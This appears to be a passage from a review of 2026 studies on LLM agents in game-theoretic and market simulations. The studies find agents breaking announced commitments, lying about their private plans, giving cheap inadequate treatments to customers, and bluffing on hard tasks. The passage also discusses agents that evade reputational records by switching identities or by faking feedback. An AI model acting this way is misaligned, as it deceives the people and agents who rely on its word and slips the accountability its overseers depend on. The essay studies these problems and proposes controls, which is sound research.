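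Language models often break promises when they face no later consequences. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play one-off versions of six well-known games and assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do. On average, the models broke these commitments in 56.6% of cases. Their written reasoning mostly did not acknowledge breaking a promise. Since the models had not chosen the announcements themselves, the figure is probably better evidence that they treat commitments lightly than that they deliberately deceive.

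Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, then had groups of five agents play the games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it could consult these scores when planning the next round. The table shows some results for groups whose agents all used the same model.

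| Game | Model | Announcements broken in the first round | Announcements broken later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (contributions to a shared fund) | GPT-5.2 | 97–100% | down to 1% |
| Public goods | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97–100% | down to 8% |
| Diner's dilemma (an equally split restaurant bill) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6–28% |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | down to 10% |
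| Diner's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| El Farol bar (fun only if fewer than half go) | Llama 4 Maverick | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma (somebody must bear a cost) | GPT-5.2 | 10% | up to 38% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In the cases with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the broken announcements were misreports when made, because they contradicted the agent's own private plan. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 usually announced its actual plan and then changed the plan.

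Where lying fell, the trust scores may not be the reason, because the experiment had no version without them. The agents may simply have learned how the others play. For example, when mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents played the diner's dilemma, almost 90% of the agents at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were all truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4, but the orders and payoffs stayed the same. Once nobody believed the announcements, agents had nothing to gain by lying or to lose by telling the truth.

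A record also does little good if receivers ignore it. One Llama agent in a group of four GPT agents kept matching their announcements of the cheap dish. It earned 0.82 per round over ten rounds, while they earned 2.37.

### Records that did not deter

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a visible record of honesty makes AI agents more truthful. In its game, 20 agents run by GPT-5 mini competed for resources over up to 40 rounds and declared in advance whom they would attack. Their actions contradicted 44% of declarations when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it said that lying was allowed. In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how truthful its neighbours had been. These summaries hardly changed the overall rate of false declarations. They reduced only backstabbing (promising peace and then attacking), which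 made up at most about 2% of declarations without the summaries. Most other false declarations were empty threats or attacks on a different target. The study counted every mismatch as a lie, so some may have been changes of plan that no record would have prevented.

In another experiment, Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents act as experts who diagnose a problem and choose a cheap or an expensive treatment, like a mechanic who recommends a new engine. Four experts served four customers for 16 rounds. In one version the experts kept their labels, so customers could recognise them, and in the other the labels changed every round.

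Expert agents told to maximise their own earnings intended to give the cheap, inadequate treatment to nearly every customer with a serious problem, whether or not customers could recognise them. Customers earned less in total with recognisable experts ($55) than with anonymous ones ($160). When the prompt gave experts no goal, recognisable experts cheated slightly less, with inadequate treatment falling by about six percentage points, and customers earned $184 instead of $103. Erlei and Meub attribute the weak effect to customers, who looked at prices and kept returning to experts who had cheated them. The agents also knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, so by backward induction a self-interested expert had no reason to be honest even with alert customers. Prompts that asked experts to care about fairness or total earnings removed nearly all of the inadequate treatment.

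Language models can use records of past behavior in some settings. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the team, and kept notes on each other between games. Players with high reputations received 46% more invitations to join teams. This gives players a reason to protect their reputations, but it does not show whether they lied less.

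All of these reputations existed only as text in a prompt, and most of the agents were told to maximise a score. The results therefore show how particular models play a described role, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. A deployed agent may have no stated fee to maximise, but Arghal and colleagues point out that it could still learn to exaggerate if its training rewarded pleasing users or keeping them engaged. None of these experiments let an agent escape its record, which would be easy for many agents in practice.

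### Agents that can change their names

The seller who defrauded 25 eBay buyers in a week abandoned one account and would have had to build up another by hand. Software can build up a new account automatically and at very little cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an operator can copy an agent's abilities almost for free, and that checks that an account belongs to a unique person do not work for software. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes that when a new identity is cheap enough, a reputational loss need not last, and reputation alone may fail to discipline the agent.

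In the Confidence Game, an agent could escape the penalty for failure by changing its name. Suppose users assume that every new agent has a 50% chance of being honest, which is in the fragile range. A strategic agent that fails could then return under another name and still earn its second fee, so it would bluff on every hard task, however patient it is. Returning agents would also lower the honest share of newcomers. If that share fell from 50% to below about 44%, users would stop delegating to any newcomers, including the honest ones.

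An agent that controls many identities can also fabricate a good reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied registries based on ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents and their feedback on blockchains. Most of the registered identities had no working agent behind them. A single feedback entry was enough to fabricate a reputation, and it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. The study found widespread manipulation by groups of linked accounts. It recommends grouping reviewers by the source of their funds and limiting how much each group's feedback counts.

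*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. Other agents could then see when a hundred endorsements came from one owner and disregard them. As *Tempting the Agent* notes, misconduct could also lead to exclusion or legal liability, and these penalties would fall on someone able to bear them.

An agent's past record may not reflect how it behaves now, even when its owner is known. The operator can replace the model behind the same name or change instructions that users never see. In the Confidence Game experiment, changing the prompt raised bluffing on hard tasks from 56% to 86%.
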